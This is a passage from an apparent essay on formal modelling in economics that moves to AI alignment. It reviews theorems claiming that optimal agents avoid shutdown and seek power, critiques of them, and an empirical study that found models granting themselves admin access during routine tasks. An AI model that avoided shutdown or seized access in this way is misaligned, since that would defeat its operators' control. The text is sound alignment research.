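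Suppose confidence collapses in the example above, so that businesses want to invest 36 less than they originally did at every interest rate and people want to hold 90 more in money. Income falls from 1,000 to 820, and the interest rate stays at 5%. The diagram can show this slump only after someone decides how far to move each curve, because it has no variable for confidence and nothing in it connects the two movements. HET Website's *The Hicks-Hansen* summarizes a broader objection by Keynes's followers Richard Kahn and Joan Robinson, that simultaneous equations have no sequence of events and so leave no place for ideas that depend on time, such as expectations and speculation.

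A different formalization might have kept more of Keynes's theory. According to Brady (2017), a strong critic of Hicks, David Champernowne's 1936 model included variables for "the state of the news" that could move both curves at once. Students who learned this model would have seen that confidence can collapse, although the model wouldn't have explained why.

Keynes had worried about this kind of problem. Two months before Hicks's article appeared, he wrote in his reply to critics that he was more attached to his basic ideas than to the forms in which he had expressed them, and that he didn't want those forms "crystallized" yet.

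In private, however, Keynes responded mildly. *The 1937 sham fight of John Hicks* (Barens, 2017) reproduces his letter of March 31, 1937, in which he told Hicks that he had "next to nothing to say by way of criticism". Keynes did object to a more general version of the model, in which investment depends on current income. He had tried such equations himself and thought they gave current income too much weight, since investors care about income over the whole life of the investment. In April he also questioned how saving and investment could determine the interest rate, according to the blog Social Democracy 21st Century (2014). Barens concludes that Keynes accepted the model but rejected Hicks's use of it to argue that Keynes's theory contained little new. The letters count against the view that Hicks imposed a model Keynes would have refused to recognize. But one polite letter isn't strong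 evidence that the model was adequate, and Keynes's objection was about expectations, which the model handled worst.

Hicks defended the model for decades, and in 1974 he still considered it a defensible representation of a central part of Keynes's theory, as Social Democracy 21st Century notes. He retreated in "IS-LM: An Explanation", published in the winter of 1980–81, partly because of the length of time the model covers. Uneasy Money's *Hicks on IS-LM and Temporary Equilibrium* (2014) quotes his explanation that Keynes's theory covered roughly a year, while his own work in the 1930s had used an imaginary "week" in which markets opened only on Monday. He had chosen a week so that nothing could happen to disturb the markets before the next Monday, but a year leaves time for many disturbances.

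Hicks also thought that an economy is in equilibrium over a period only if events go as people expected. A new policy usually isn't what they expected, so the model is least reliable for analyzing policy, the use that made it popular. He concluded that it survived mainly as "a classroom gadget", in a passage that Asymptosis' *IS-LM* reproduces. He did allow economists to apply the model to a past year after checking that the gap between the model and reality was small enough to ignore. But he warned, in a passage quoted by InvestSMART, that this assumption is hardest to accept at turning points, which are the most interesting years.

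Hicks had listed some of these problems in his original 1937 article. He ended it by calling the apparatus "terribly rough and ready", and he admitted that it neglects the timing of events. Most people who learned the diagram from textbooks never read those caveats.

### How much it mattered

Backhouse and Laidler, in *What was lost with IS-LM*, argue that economists lost much more than parts of Keynes's book. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ralph Hawtrey in Britain had explained booms and slumps through the continual creation and repayment of bank loans. A group of Swedish economists had analyzed sequences of periods in which people made plans at the start and some of those plans had failed by the end. Economists dropped these ideas because a model of a single equilibrium had no place for them, not because evidence had refuted them. Backhouse and Laidler also blame Keynes, who had simplified the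 earlier theories before Hicks simplified Keynes's theory.

The diagram has only one interest rate, which became a problem when there was inflation. If a business borrows at 7% and expects prices to rise by 4%, the real cost of the loan is about 3%. Investment depends on this real rate, but the choice between holding money and lending it depends on the 7%. The diagram therefore works only if people expect no inflation or if someone adds their expectations separately. Irving Fisher had explained the difference between the two rates long before Keynes wrote. It became hard to ignore in the 1970s, when many countries had high inflation and rising unemployment together, and economists added expected inflation to their standard models.

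Backhouse and Laidler think that policymakers who used the simpler model for about two decades may have made that inflation worse. This is hard to establish, because governments had other reasons for their policies and the oil price shocks also raised inflation. It is clearer that economists had once understood an idea that most of them then neglected for a generation, until events forced them to recover it.

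### The big push

In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, the economist Paul Krugman describes an idea that disappeared for longer. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan published it in 1943. Suppose a poor country moves 20,000 underemployed farm workers into a new shoe factory. The factory will probably fail, because its workers won't spend all their wages on shoes and nobody else can afford many. But if investors open factories in many industries at once, the workers in each become customers of the others. A country could therefore stay poor even though modern factories would make it richer, and a coordinated "big push" could help it escape poverty.

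This argument needs economies of scale. Otherwise an investor could start with a tiny shoe factory and expand as the market grew. But economies of scale usually lead to a few large firms that can influence prices, and until the 1970s economists knew how to model a whole economy only if every firm was too small to influence prices. According to Krugman, students in the 1970s found Rosenstein-Rodan more incomprehensible than wrong. Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus farm labor inspired a huge literature in the same period, and Krugman thinks this was because the theory left out economies of scale and so suited the available tools.

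Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny finally produced a simple model of the big push in 1989. Krugman gives a shorter version, to which we can add numbers. A country makes many goods and has 100 workers for each. In traditional production, each worker earns a wage of 1 by making one unit, which sells for 1. Each good could also have one modern factory, which needs 40 workers to operate at all and another 0.4 workers for each unit. The factory has to pay a wage of 1.4 to attract workers, and it can't charge more than 1 because traditional producers would undercut it. People divide their spending equally among the goods.

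A lone factory sells 100 units, since it is too small to change total income. It needs 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 80 workers and pays them 112, so it loses 12. If every good has a factory, the same 100 workers per good can make (100 − 40)/0.4 = 150 units. Each factory then receives 150 and pays 140 in wages, leaving a profit of 10. The wages and profits are exactly enough to buy all the goods.

We can also calculate what happens when only some of the industries modernize:

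| Share of goods with factories | Sales per good | Wages paid by each factory | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factory | 100 | 112 | −12 |
| Half | 114 | 120 | −6 |
| Three quarters | 127 | 127 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 140 | 10 |

With these numbers, investors make money only if more than three quarters of the industries modernize together. A push that reaches half the economy therefore fails, and no investor has a reason to go first.

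The model also corrects Rosenstein-Rodan's informal argument, which makes the trap sound inevitable. In the model, the trap exists only if the modern wage is between 1.25 and 1.5. Below 1.25, a lone factory is profitable and the country industrializes without help. Above 1.5, factories lose money even if everyone builds one. Krugman considers this one of the main benefits of a model, because it makes people want to measure the wage difference instead of just believing the story. He also reports that before 1989 many economists considered the big push nonsensical, because they thought firms would surely adopt better technology if it existed.

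### Was the loss worth it?

Krugman compares the episode to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps drew on travelers' reports and showed real cities and rivers in the interior, along with men with mouths in their stomachs. As mapmakers became more rigorous, they stopped accepting such reports, and by the eighteenth century the coastline was accurate but the interior was blank. Explorers later filled it in again with much better information.

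He concludes that a temporary loss of knowledge "may be the price of progress", and thinks economists were basically right to insist on models. But he calls the story sad and wishes it had gone differently, so he stops short of saying the loss was worthwhile. He also admits that the 1989 model takes only three pages and two equations, and that someone could seemingly have written it in 1955. If so, rigor didn't require economists to ignore the big push for thirty years, because they could have modeled it crudely if anyone had thought the idea important enough to try.

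In *Comment on "Toward a Counter-Counterrevolution in Development Theory," by Krugman* (1993), a reply to a related paper, Joseph Stiglitz disputes this history. He says that economists at Cambridge, Stanford and elsewhere never stopped studying economies of scale, and that in the 1960s they published formal growth models that included them. He thinks the popularity of free-market ideas is a better explanation than a shortage of models for why economists ignored the big push. On this account, a neat model in 1955 wouldn't have changed their minds.

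Stiglitz also objects to the model itself. It depends on a shortage of local customers, but a country that trades can sell abroad. In our example, a lone factory that exported 50 units could sell 150 in total and make a profit of 10, the same as if every industry had modernized, so the trap would disappear. Stiglitz accepts that the argument might still apply to goods and services that are hard to trade. More generally, he argues that modeling an idea "proves almost nothing" about whether the idea is true or important. The model shows only that the idea is consistent, although it also helps people ask better questions.

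Backhouse and Laidler answer Krugman differently. They call it "Panglossian" to assume that researchers eventually recover whatever they drop, because the tools they develop in the meantime affect what they can see when they return. When economists started to model time and expectations again in the 1970s, many assumed that markets always clear. They could then study people's plans for the future, but the assumption ruled out the possibility that those plans might systematically fail to fit together, which was what Hawtrey's Swedish contemporaries had cared about most. Backhouse and Laidler admit that nobody knows what economists would have found if they had continued the Swedish work.

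Krugman's own work on trade is a similar case. He said in his Nobel lecture that the plain-English version of his theory of trade and economies of scale came after the mathematics, apart from some remarks by Paul Samuelson. In *Paul Krugman* (2018), Gruen lists a dozen authors who had written about the subject between 1959 and 1978, and complains that trade theorists should have paid attention to them without waiting for a model. The knowledge did exist, but many of those authors hadn't shown how their observations fit together, which a model can do.

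### What general equilibrium theory proved

General equilibrium theory studies all the markets in an economy at once. In 1874 Léon Walras described general equilibrium as a system of equations, one for each market, and argued that the system had a solution because it had as many equations as unknown prices. This argument isn't valid, since *x*² = −1 is one equation with one unknown, and no real number solves it.

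In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, a market economy has a set of prices at which no good is in short supply. A simplified version of the proof starts with a rule that takes any list of prices and raises the relative prices of goods for which demand exceeds supply. If the rule is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged, and at those prices no good is in short supply. Arrow and Debreu had each shown in 1951 that in such an equilibrium, nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This gave a precise form to Adam Smith's suggestion that markets turn private interest into public benefit.

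Unlike Smith's metaphor, the precise form requires that firms can't influence prices and that production has no economies of scale, which excludes Rosenstein-Rodan's shoe factory. The version that covers uncertainty also needs a market today for every good in every possible future. An umbrella delivered next March if it rains is a different good from one delivered if it doesn't. Traders would have to list the possible futures, as Savage's theory also requires. According to *Hicks on Time and Money* (1984), neoclassical economics tends to exclude situations in which nobody can make such a list, whereas Keynesian economics has to include them. One advantage of a theorem over a metaphor is that anyone who reads it can find its conditions, even though people who cite this one in favor of free markets often omit them.

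The proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that there is only one, or that an economy will reach it. Economists hoped to prove more by assuming that every consumer makes rational choices, but between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that this assumption isn't enough. It guarantees only that total demand changes continuously with prices, that total demand depends only on relative prices, and that the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell. Any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some group of rational consumers, as long as there are at least as many consumers as goods and no price is too close to zero.

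A two-person economy shows how total demand for a good can rise with its price even when everyone is rational. Anna owns 100 apples and always eats three apples with each loaf of bread. Ben owns 100 loaves and always eats three loaves with each apple. If apples and loaves both cost $1, Anna wants 75 apples and Ben wants 25, so the market clears. If the price of apples doubles, Ben wants only 20, but Anna wants almost 86 because her apples have made her richer. Total demand rises to about 106, but there are only 100 apples. If shortages push prices up, apples keep getting more expensive relative to bread until Ben's loaves are worthless. This is a second equilibrium, in which Anna has all the apples and Ben has none. A small initial fall in the price of apples would instead have made apples worthless and left Ben with all the bread.

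Anna and Ben both act rationally, but prices also change how rich people are, and the assumption of rationality doesn't restrict who owns what. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory still has testable consequences if economists can observe individual incomes as well as prices. But it doesn't justify the common belief that competitive markets settle at a single, stable set of prices.

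This is the clearest success of the three cases. Economists had believed for a century that a complete theory of individual choice would produce a theory of markets. Only an exact theory could show that it wouldn't, and Debreu helped both to build the framework and to find its limits. Many economists responded less well, and continued to model a whole country as one "representative" consumer, which avoids the problem by treating Anna and Ben as one person. Alan Kirman argued in 1992 that this assumption has no good justification, since such a consumer can prefer one policy when every real person prefers the other.

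### Rewards for precision

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" for writing that looks like mathematical theory but connects its words only loosely to its symbols. His good example is Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which a symbol for capital refers to machines, buildings and other things that people can count and price. His bad examples include a model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott with an input called "location", which Romer complained had no unit of measurement and didn't correspond to anything a person could observe. Rota had made the same complaint about philosophers' use of logical symbols.

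Romer thought that mathiness could spread through the process Akerlof had described for used cars. If readers can't easily tell good theory from bad, they will trust all of it less, and careful authors will get less credit for their care. Romer took most of his examples from economists who opposed his own approach to growth, so the individual accusations need checking, but his account of how mathiness spreads doesn't depend on them.

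George Akerlof's *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) argues that economics rewards "hard" work, meaning precise work, more than it rewards important work. Economists therefore neglect important subjects that are difficult to treat precisely. One of his examples is the profession's failure to anticipate the financial crisis of 2008.

This can happen even if everyone values importance. Suppose the value of an article is its precision plus its importance. Reviewers can see exactly how precise it is, but their guesses about its importance contain errors that vary as much as importance itself. They should therefore count only half of any apparent difference in importance. An author then gets twice as much credit for an improvement in precision as for an equal improvement in importance. Asking these reviewers to care more about importance won't help, because they are already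 doing their job as well as possible and would need better ways to judge it.

Akerlof recommends more tolerance in publication and promotion. This would presumably let in more bad work, because vague articles are harder to refute. He accepts some of that risk when he argues that the present system too often keeps out good work.

### Choosing among models

Dani Rodrik defends mathematical economics in *Economics Rules* (2015), although he shares many of these criticisms. He argues that economics advances by collecting models, each of which describes one mechanism, rather than by replacing them all with a single true one. In his view, economists go wrong when they treat *a* model as *the* model, and their skill lies in choosing one that suits the situation.

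Minimum wages are a simple example. In a competitive labor market, a minimum wage above the going rate reduces employment. But suppose a town's only employer has ten workers at $10 an hour and would have to pay $11 to attract another. If all the workers must get the same wage, the eleventh costs $21 an hour, $11 plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten, so the employer won't hire someone whose work brings in $15 an hour. If the law sets a minimum of $12, the others already get $12, so the eleventh worker costs only $12 and gets the job. Both models are correct, and an economist has to find out which kind of market the town has.

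Rodrik suggests concentrating on a model's critical assumptions, the ones that would change the conclusion if made more realistic. He would then check whether the mechanism is operating and whether the model's other implications are true. In this example, the assumed number of buyers of labor is critical, but the assumption that all workers are equally good probably isn't.

The method is harder to use when nobody can check the critical assumption. Gruen describes a 1985 model by James Brander and Barbara Spencer in which one domestic and one foreign firm share a market, and a government can benefit its country by subsidizing exports. A year later Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman reversed the result by assuming that the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities. Airbus and Boeing do some of both. Gruen concludes that the two models tell us almost nothing about their rivalry. That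 seems too harsh, because together the models show that the case for a subsidy is fragile. But an adviser who had only one of them could have been confidently wrong and would have had no way to tell.

### What carries over to alignment

Alignment researchers face the same incentives that Akerlof describes, probably in a stronger form. A reviewer can check a proof about an AI agent but has little basis for judging whether the proof's definition of "agent" will apply to future systems. This gives researchers who need publications or grants another reason to prefer tractable definitions. The early lead of those definitions can become permanent, as in Arthur's adoption model.

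The result of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu also closely parallels Shah's example of the twitching robot. The economists showed that rational consumers can produce almost any total demand, and Shah showed that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function. In both cases the assumption of rationality ruled out less than people had thought, so the missing constraints had to come from elsewhere, such as facts about incomes or about how people train AI systems. Before relying on a definition, researchers can ask which behaviors it rules out and try to prove that it rules out almost none.

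Rodrik's advice applies where alignment researchers have several workable definitions, none of which has to replace the others. For example, a purely behavioral definition of resisting shutdown suits an operator who needs to know whether the off switch works, while one that includes intent suits a researcher who wants to predict what a system will do in a new situation.

Economists can't redesign consumers to fit a theory, but engineers can sometimes design an AI system to satisfy a formal condition. A definition of corrigibility could therefore be useful even if no existing system satisfies it, as long as it describes something that operators want and engineers can build.

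The most important difference between the two fields is that economists have more evidence. Economies produce data on prices, wages and unemployment without anyone running an experiment, and the inflation of the 1970s contradicted models that didn't allow for it. Alignment researchers can test current systems, as Schlatter and colleagues did with their shutdown script, but they have much less evidence about systems capable enough to evade their operators, and might get it only from a serious failure. Even with plentiful data, economists took about thirty years to restore expectations to their standard model. Policymakers couldn't wait that long, so they used the version they had. Companies that deploy AI systems will probably also use whatever definition of safe behavior is available.

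## Did the power-seeking theorems formalize the right idea?

Alignment researchers have turned one of their best-known warnings, instrumental convergence, into theorems. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, including survival, resources and information. The argument about the coffee robot and its off button is one case of this idea.

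Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the concept of power played little explicit role in either argument. Later researchers adopted the word because resources, information and survival all increase an agent's ability to get what it wants. But "power" also suggests power over people, which a robot doesn't need in order to charge its battery.

### Optimal policies and POWER

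The theorems are about agents in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number for each time step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy selects an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

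In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in its conference version in 2021, optimal policies are the formal counterpart of "highly intelligent agents". Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V(s) be the total that an optimal policy obtains starting from state s, and R(s) the reward for s itself. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of V(s) − R(s),

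where the average is over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. A shutdown state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can go straight to either of two end states and stay there, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With k end states, POWER is k/(k + 1).

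Turner and colleagues compare POWER with an older measure called empowerment, which is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. Someone has to choose n, and in one of their examples the answer alternates between odd and even n, a problem that POWER avoids.

### Shutdown and k other endings

Suppose a robot can either enter a shutdown state or go down a hallway to any of k other end states. It stays wherever it ends up, and the discount factor γ is so close to 1 that only the final state matters. If the rewards for the k + 1 end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(k + 1) and going down the hallway with probability k/(k + 1). The probability for the hallway is 75% if it leads to three end states and 99% if it leads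 to ninety-nine.

The hallway's POWER is also k/(k + 1) if the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is a coincidence, because the probability would stay the same under any other continuous distribution, while POWER would generally change.

The example is a reply to critics who had dismissed worries about power-seeking as anthropomorphism. The robot usually avoids shutdown because there are more ways for one of the other endings to be best than for shutdown to be best, not because it fears death or wants to dominate anyone.

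Nobody chooses a real reward function by drawing random numbers, however, so Turner and colleagues count permutations instead. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, with a cherry or with an apple, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

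| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Survival is best in four of the six cases, or k/(k + 1) with k = 2. The same is true of any three distinct numbers.

### The general theorem

The theorem compares two actions, *a* and *b*, using the same kind of count, taken over every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. Action *a* "tends to be optimal" over *b* if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favor *a* as favor *b*. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions.

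The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. Each option the agent has after *b* is described by how often the agent would visit each state. If swapping some pairs of states turns every one of these options into an option the agent has after *a*, then *a* offers a copy of *b*'s options. If the agent can also reach the states that follow *a* and *b* only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one), then *a* tends to be optimal at every discount rate. It also tends to lead to more POWER if the agent can't return to its starting point after *b*.

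The proof pairs each reward function under which *b* is strictly better with one under which *a* is strictly better. Swapping the rewards produces the partner, because the agent can then get from *a* everything it previously got from *b*. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so no two share a partner, and *b* can't be strictly better under a majority of reward functions.

Few environments have this exact symmetry, because a little irregular randomness breaks it. Turner and colleagues also prove an easier result for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. When several end states are available, these agents tend not to end up in any particular one. Programmers often represent shutdown as a state with no exits, so the agents tend to avoid it. But the same result applies to every other single end state, such as a robot staying forever in the exact center of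 a room, so this tendency alone doesn't show that the agents resist shutdown.

Two examples in the paper's appendices show how POWER can differ from the ordinary idea of power. In one, the agent can take a longer route that keeps three final destinations open or a shorter one that keeps only two open. With evenly distributed rewards, the longer route has a POWER of 3/4 and the shorter one 2/3. The shorter route is still optimal two thirds of the time, because the longer one is better only when the extra destination has the highest reward. So it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

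The other example shows that POWER counts outcomes an agent could reach only by luck. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Suppose a room on the left leads to two end states that are easy to reach. A room on the right leads to one easy end state and two others, each of which requires finding one correct action among an astronomical number. POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. A real agent would almost never find those two actions, so its average result on the right would be only 1/2. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows, which sensibly gives the agent more power in the left room, but their main theorems use the original definition.

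### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

Richard Ngo made his claim that some models leave their users understanding less in an argument with Alex Turner, the paper's lead author, about the use of optimal policies. Ngo thought that an optimal policy is a different phenomenon from the behavior of a trained system, not an approximation to it. He pointed out that the optimal policy for humans would probably involve being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. He compared optimal policies in small environments to a cheat sheet, which can produce the same answers as skill in easy cases.

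Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy. He also compared his model to the spherical cow of the physicists' joke, arguing that it makes sense to start with a sphere and then ask which differences from a real cow matter. Ngo answered that the convergence proofs don't cover the neural networks people actually use. He also thought Turner could make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight, so that it would swallow the hill instead of rolling down it.

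Turner's best argument was that a theory can rule out some behavior without predicting exactly what an agent will do. He couldn't guess Garry Kasparov's opening move, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that an agent can achieve most goals more easily if it stays switched on, a highly capable agent can see it too, even if its policy is far from optimal.

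That deals with the complaint about optimality fairly well, but Ngo also doubted that the goals networks learn resemble a sample of possible reward functions. For example, training might easily produce rule-following agents and only rarely produce agents that plan to bring about outcomes. A rule-following agent could earn high rewards in training without any use for power. Turner agreed that this was important, and he shared the intuition that the result might fail for goals that depend on whole histories. Rohin Shah, one of his coauthors, had used such a goal to describe a twitching robot as maximizing expected utility.

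Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that had made the work "way less impactful". He still read the theorems more narrowly, as applying to a planning agent's internal utility function, not to the reward function its developers used. The two can differ because training with a reward function changes a network but doesn't necessarily make that function the network's goal.

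Using optimal policies to represent intelligent agents was premature, by Turner's own later judgment. But the paper was careful about its scope. It left learned policies for future work and warned that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Ngo rejected the formalization but not the conclusion. His case for it, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), starts from the goals a system acquires in training. He argues that many such goals reward power-seeking, and that a system with misaligned goals would behave well only while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior.

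### Two attempts to repair the theorems

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A procedure that takes settings, such as a reward function, and produces a decision is retargetable from A to B if some permutation of the settings makes it choose B whenever the original settings made it choose A. If there are n such permutations, and they always produce distinct, allowable settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, we can swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's or with the apple's, so n is 2.

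The new definition removes an unrealistic assumption and covers many imperfect agents, including some that learn by trial and error. But it is too broad, because it also covers procedures that have no goals. For example, a procedure that ignores its settings and picks one of the three endings at random meets the definition because it survives two thirds of the time, though few people would say it seeks power.

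Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the link between retargetability and ability with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects items from many rooms. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards are. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the reward for the sword is high enough. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. Better methods plausibly will be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can train an agent to do many different things. Whether this makes power-seeking more likely depends on which settings count as allowable. If we include only reward functions that a developer might really choose, permuting one of them can easily produce a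 reward function outside that set, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals an agent might learn that would make its behavior in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

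Suppose the agent enters a situation unlike anything in training and can either shut down or continue. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of states it has never seen, so we can permute those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. If the agent can revisit n other states often enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of them turns a goal that favors shutdown into one that favors avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each set of permutations favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% if n is 9.

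The model of shutdown has also changed. In the earlier theorem the agent collects the reward for its shutdown state forever, whereas here it collects that reward only once. Both are reasonable ways to formalize "shutdown", but they can lead to opposite choices. Suppose shutdown is worth 5, the only alternative is a state worth 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. In the earlier model the agent shuts down, because 5 per step is better than 1. In the new one it stays on, because 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is more than a single reward of 5.

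Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions clearly. The agent has to learn a goal, training has to select this goal at random from the compatible ones, and the new situation must not lead back to any state from training. *The Veto Variable* (2026), though generally sympathetic to the theorems, observes that these assumptions move the idealization from optimality to training instead of removing it. Random selection is the hardest assumption to accept, because it means that an agent which obeyed its operators in a million situations could have any attitude toward obeying them in the next one. Networks don't generalize at random, though they sometimes generalize badly, as in CoinRun.

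### Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) asks whether the theorems support the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
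- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom inferred that agents are likely to pursue things like resources from the fact that having them would help agents achieve their goals. Thorstad objects, as he does to the shutdown argument, that an agent can have many goals at once. He says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue these things to a catastrophic degree.

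He objects that the theorems are mostly not about why an AI would try to take over. They suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, which would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An agent with more POWER is only better able to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save the whales.

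Thorstad next replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the agent's options elsewhere, so the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. If the hallway example has three ordinary end states and 97 states in Dreamland, Dreamland is optimal with a probability of 97%.

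If this prediction is right, developers can easily solve the shutdown problem. If it is wrong, presumably the agent sees little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, in which case we can infer very little about what an agent will do from the number of states in a model. This is his most damaging objection, because the result depends on how someone chose to divide the world into states. Savage's theory had a similar weakness, since a small world and a more detailed one could give different probabilities. A defender could count only the differences that matter to the agent, but those depend on what it learned in training, which the original theorem leaves out.

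Finally, Thorstad argues that permutations of an agent's values are weak evidence of how it will behave, because the agent acts on the values it has. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Robbery has the higher value in half of the permutations. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of them, but Thorstad is no more dangerous than before. The count would matter only if he could easily have ended up with the permuted values, and his upbringing made that unlikely. He thinks training can also make such values unlikely in an AI system. That is an empirical claim too, and he hasn't proved it, but the burden of proof is on those who treat the permutations as probabilities.

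### A more general theorem

The best available reply is Tarsney's response to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He replaces the Markov decision process with a finite tree of choices and chance events, in which an agent maximizes expected utility over the final outcomes. The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that need only treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utilities, and have zero probability of making the agent indifferent to everything.

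In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it allows the agent to bring about every lottery that the other allows, and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the additional options extend the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival is more powerful than death in the simple sense, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing and get roughly the result its death would have produced.

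This definition avoids the Dreamland problem because it doesn't count states. An agent in Dreamland can't bring about anything outside it, so Dreamland isn't more powerful however many sheep it contains. The disadvantage is that most real choices involve giving something up, so neither position includes all the options of the other. Tarsney offers broader definitions that allow outcomes to be swapped, but these bring back the Dreamland problem.

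He also proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first position, because it can rule out the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. We can't say which position gives more power until we know which goals the agent is likely to have.

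The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximizer would find this attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up too much. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a lot about an AI that has a real chance of taking over the world, but much less about one that has many rivals of similar strength.

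That partly answers the complaint that the theorems have nothing to do with catastrophe, but not the objection about permutations, because Tarsney still assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals. He says he hasn't argued that real AI goals are anything like random. He suggests that, given such ignorance, the agent is as likely to be averse to power as attracted to it. But a company that trains its models not to seize power has some information about their goals, although it may be wrong about how well the training worked.

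The theorems formalized part of the right idea. They made goal realization precise and showed that an agent could avoid shutdown without any survival instinct. They didn't formalize goal pursuit, because counting permutations doesn't give the probability that a trained system will behave a certain way. The phrase "tend to seek power" makes this easy to miss, a problem Rota warned about with mathematical terms that keep their everyday names. For example, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) cites the original theorem for the idea that capable goal-directed systems will naturally seek power to accomplish "any goal". The theorem makes a much weaker claim, which covers most permutations of a reward function in certain environments.

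### Do AI systems seek power?

Theorems about random goals, flawed or not, can't show whether a particular AI system is dangerous. *The Veto Variable* accepts that it is still an open empirical question whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable. Researchers have to study those models to answer it.

Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them 2,800 routine tasks in total. They looked for actions that went beyond what a task required, such as a model adding its own key to an administrator account while configuring remote access. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated that models sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases. The judges caught every case in a separate test where the prompts explicitly asked for power-seeking, so the low rates are probably not due to the method missing obvious examples.

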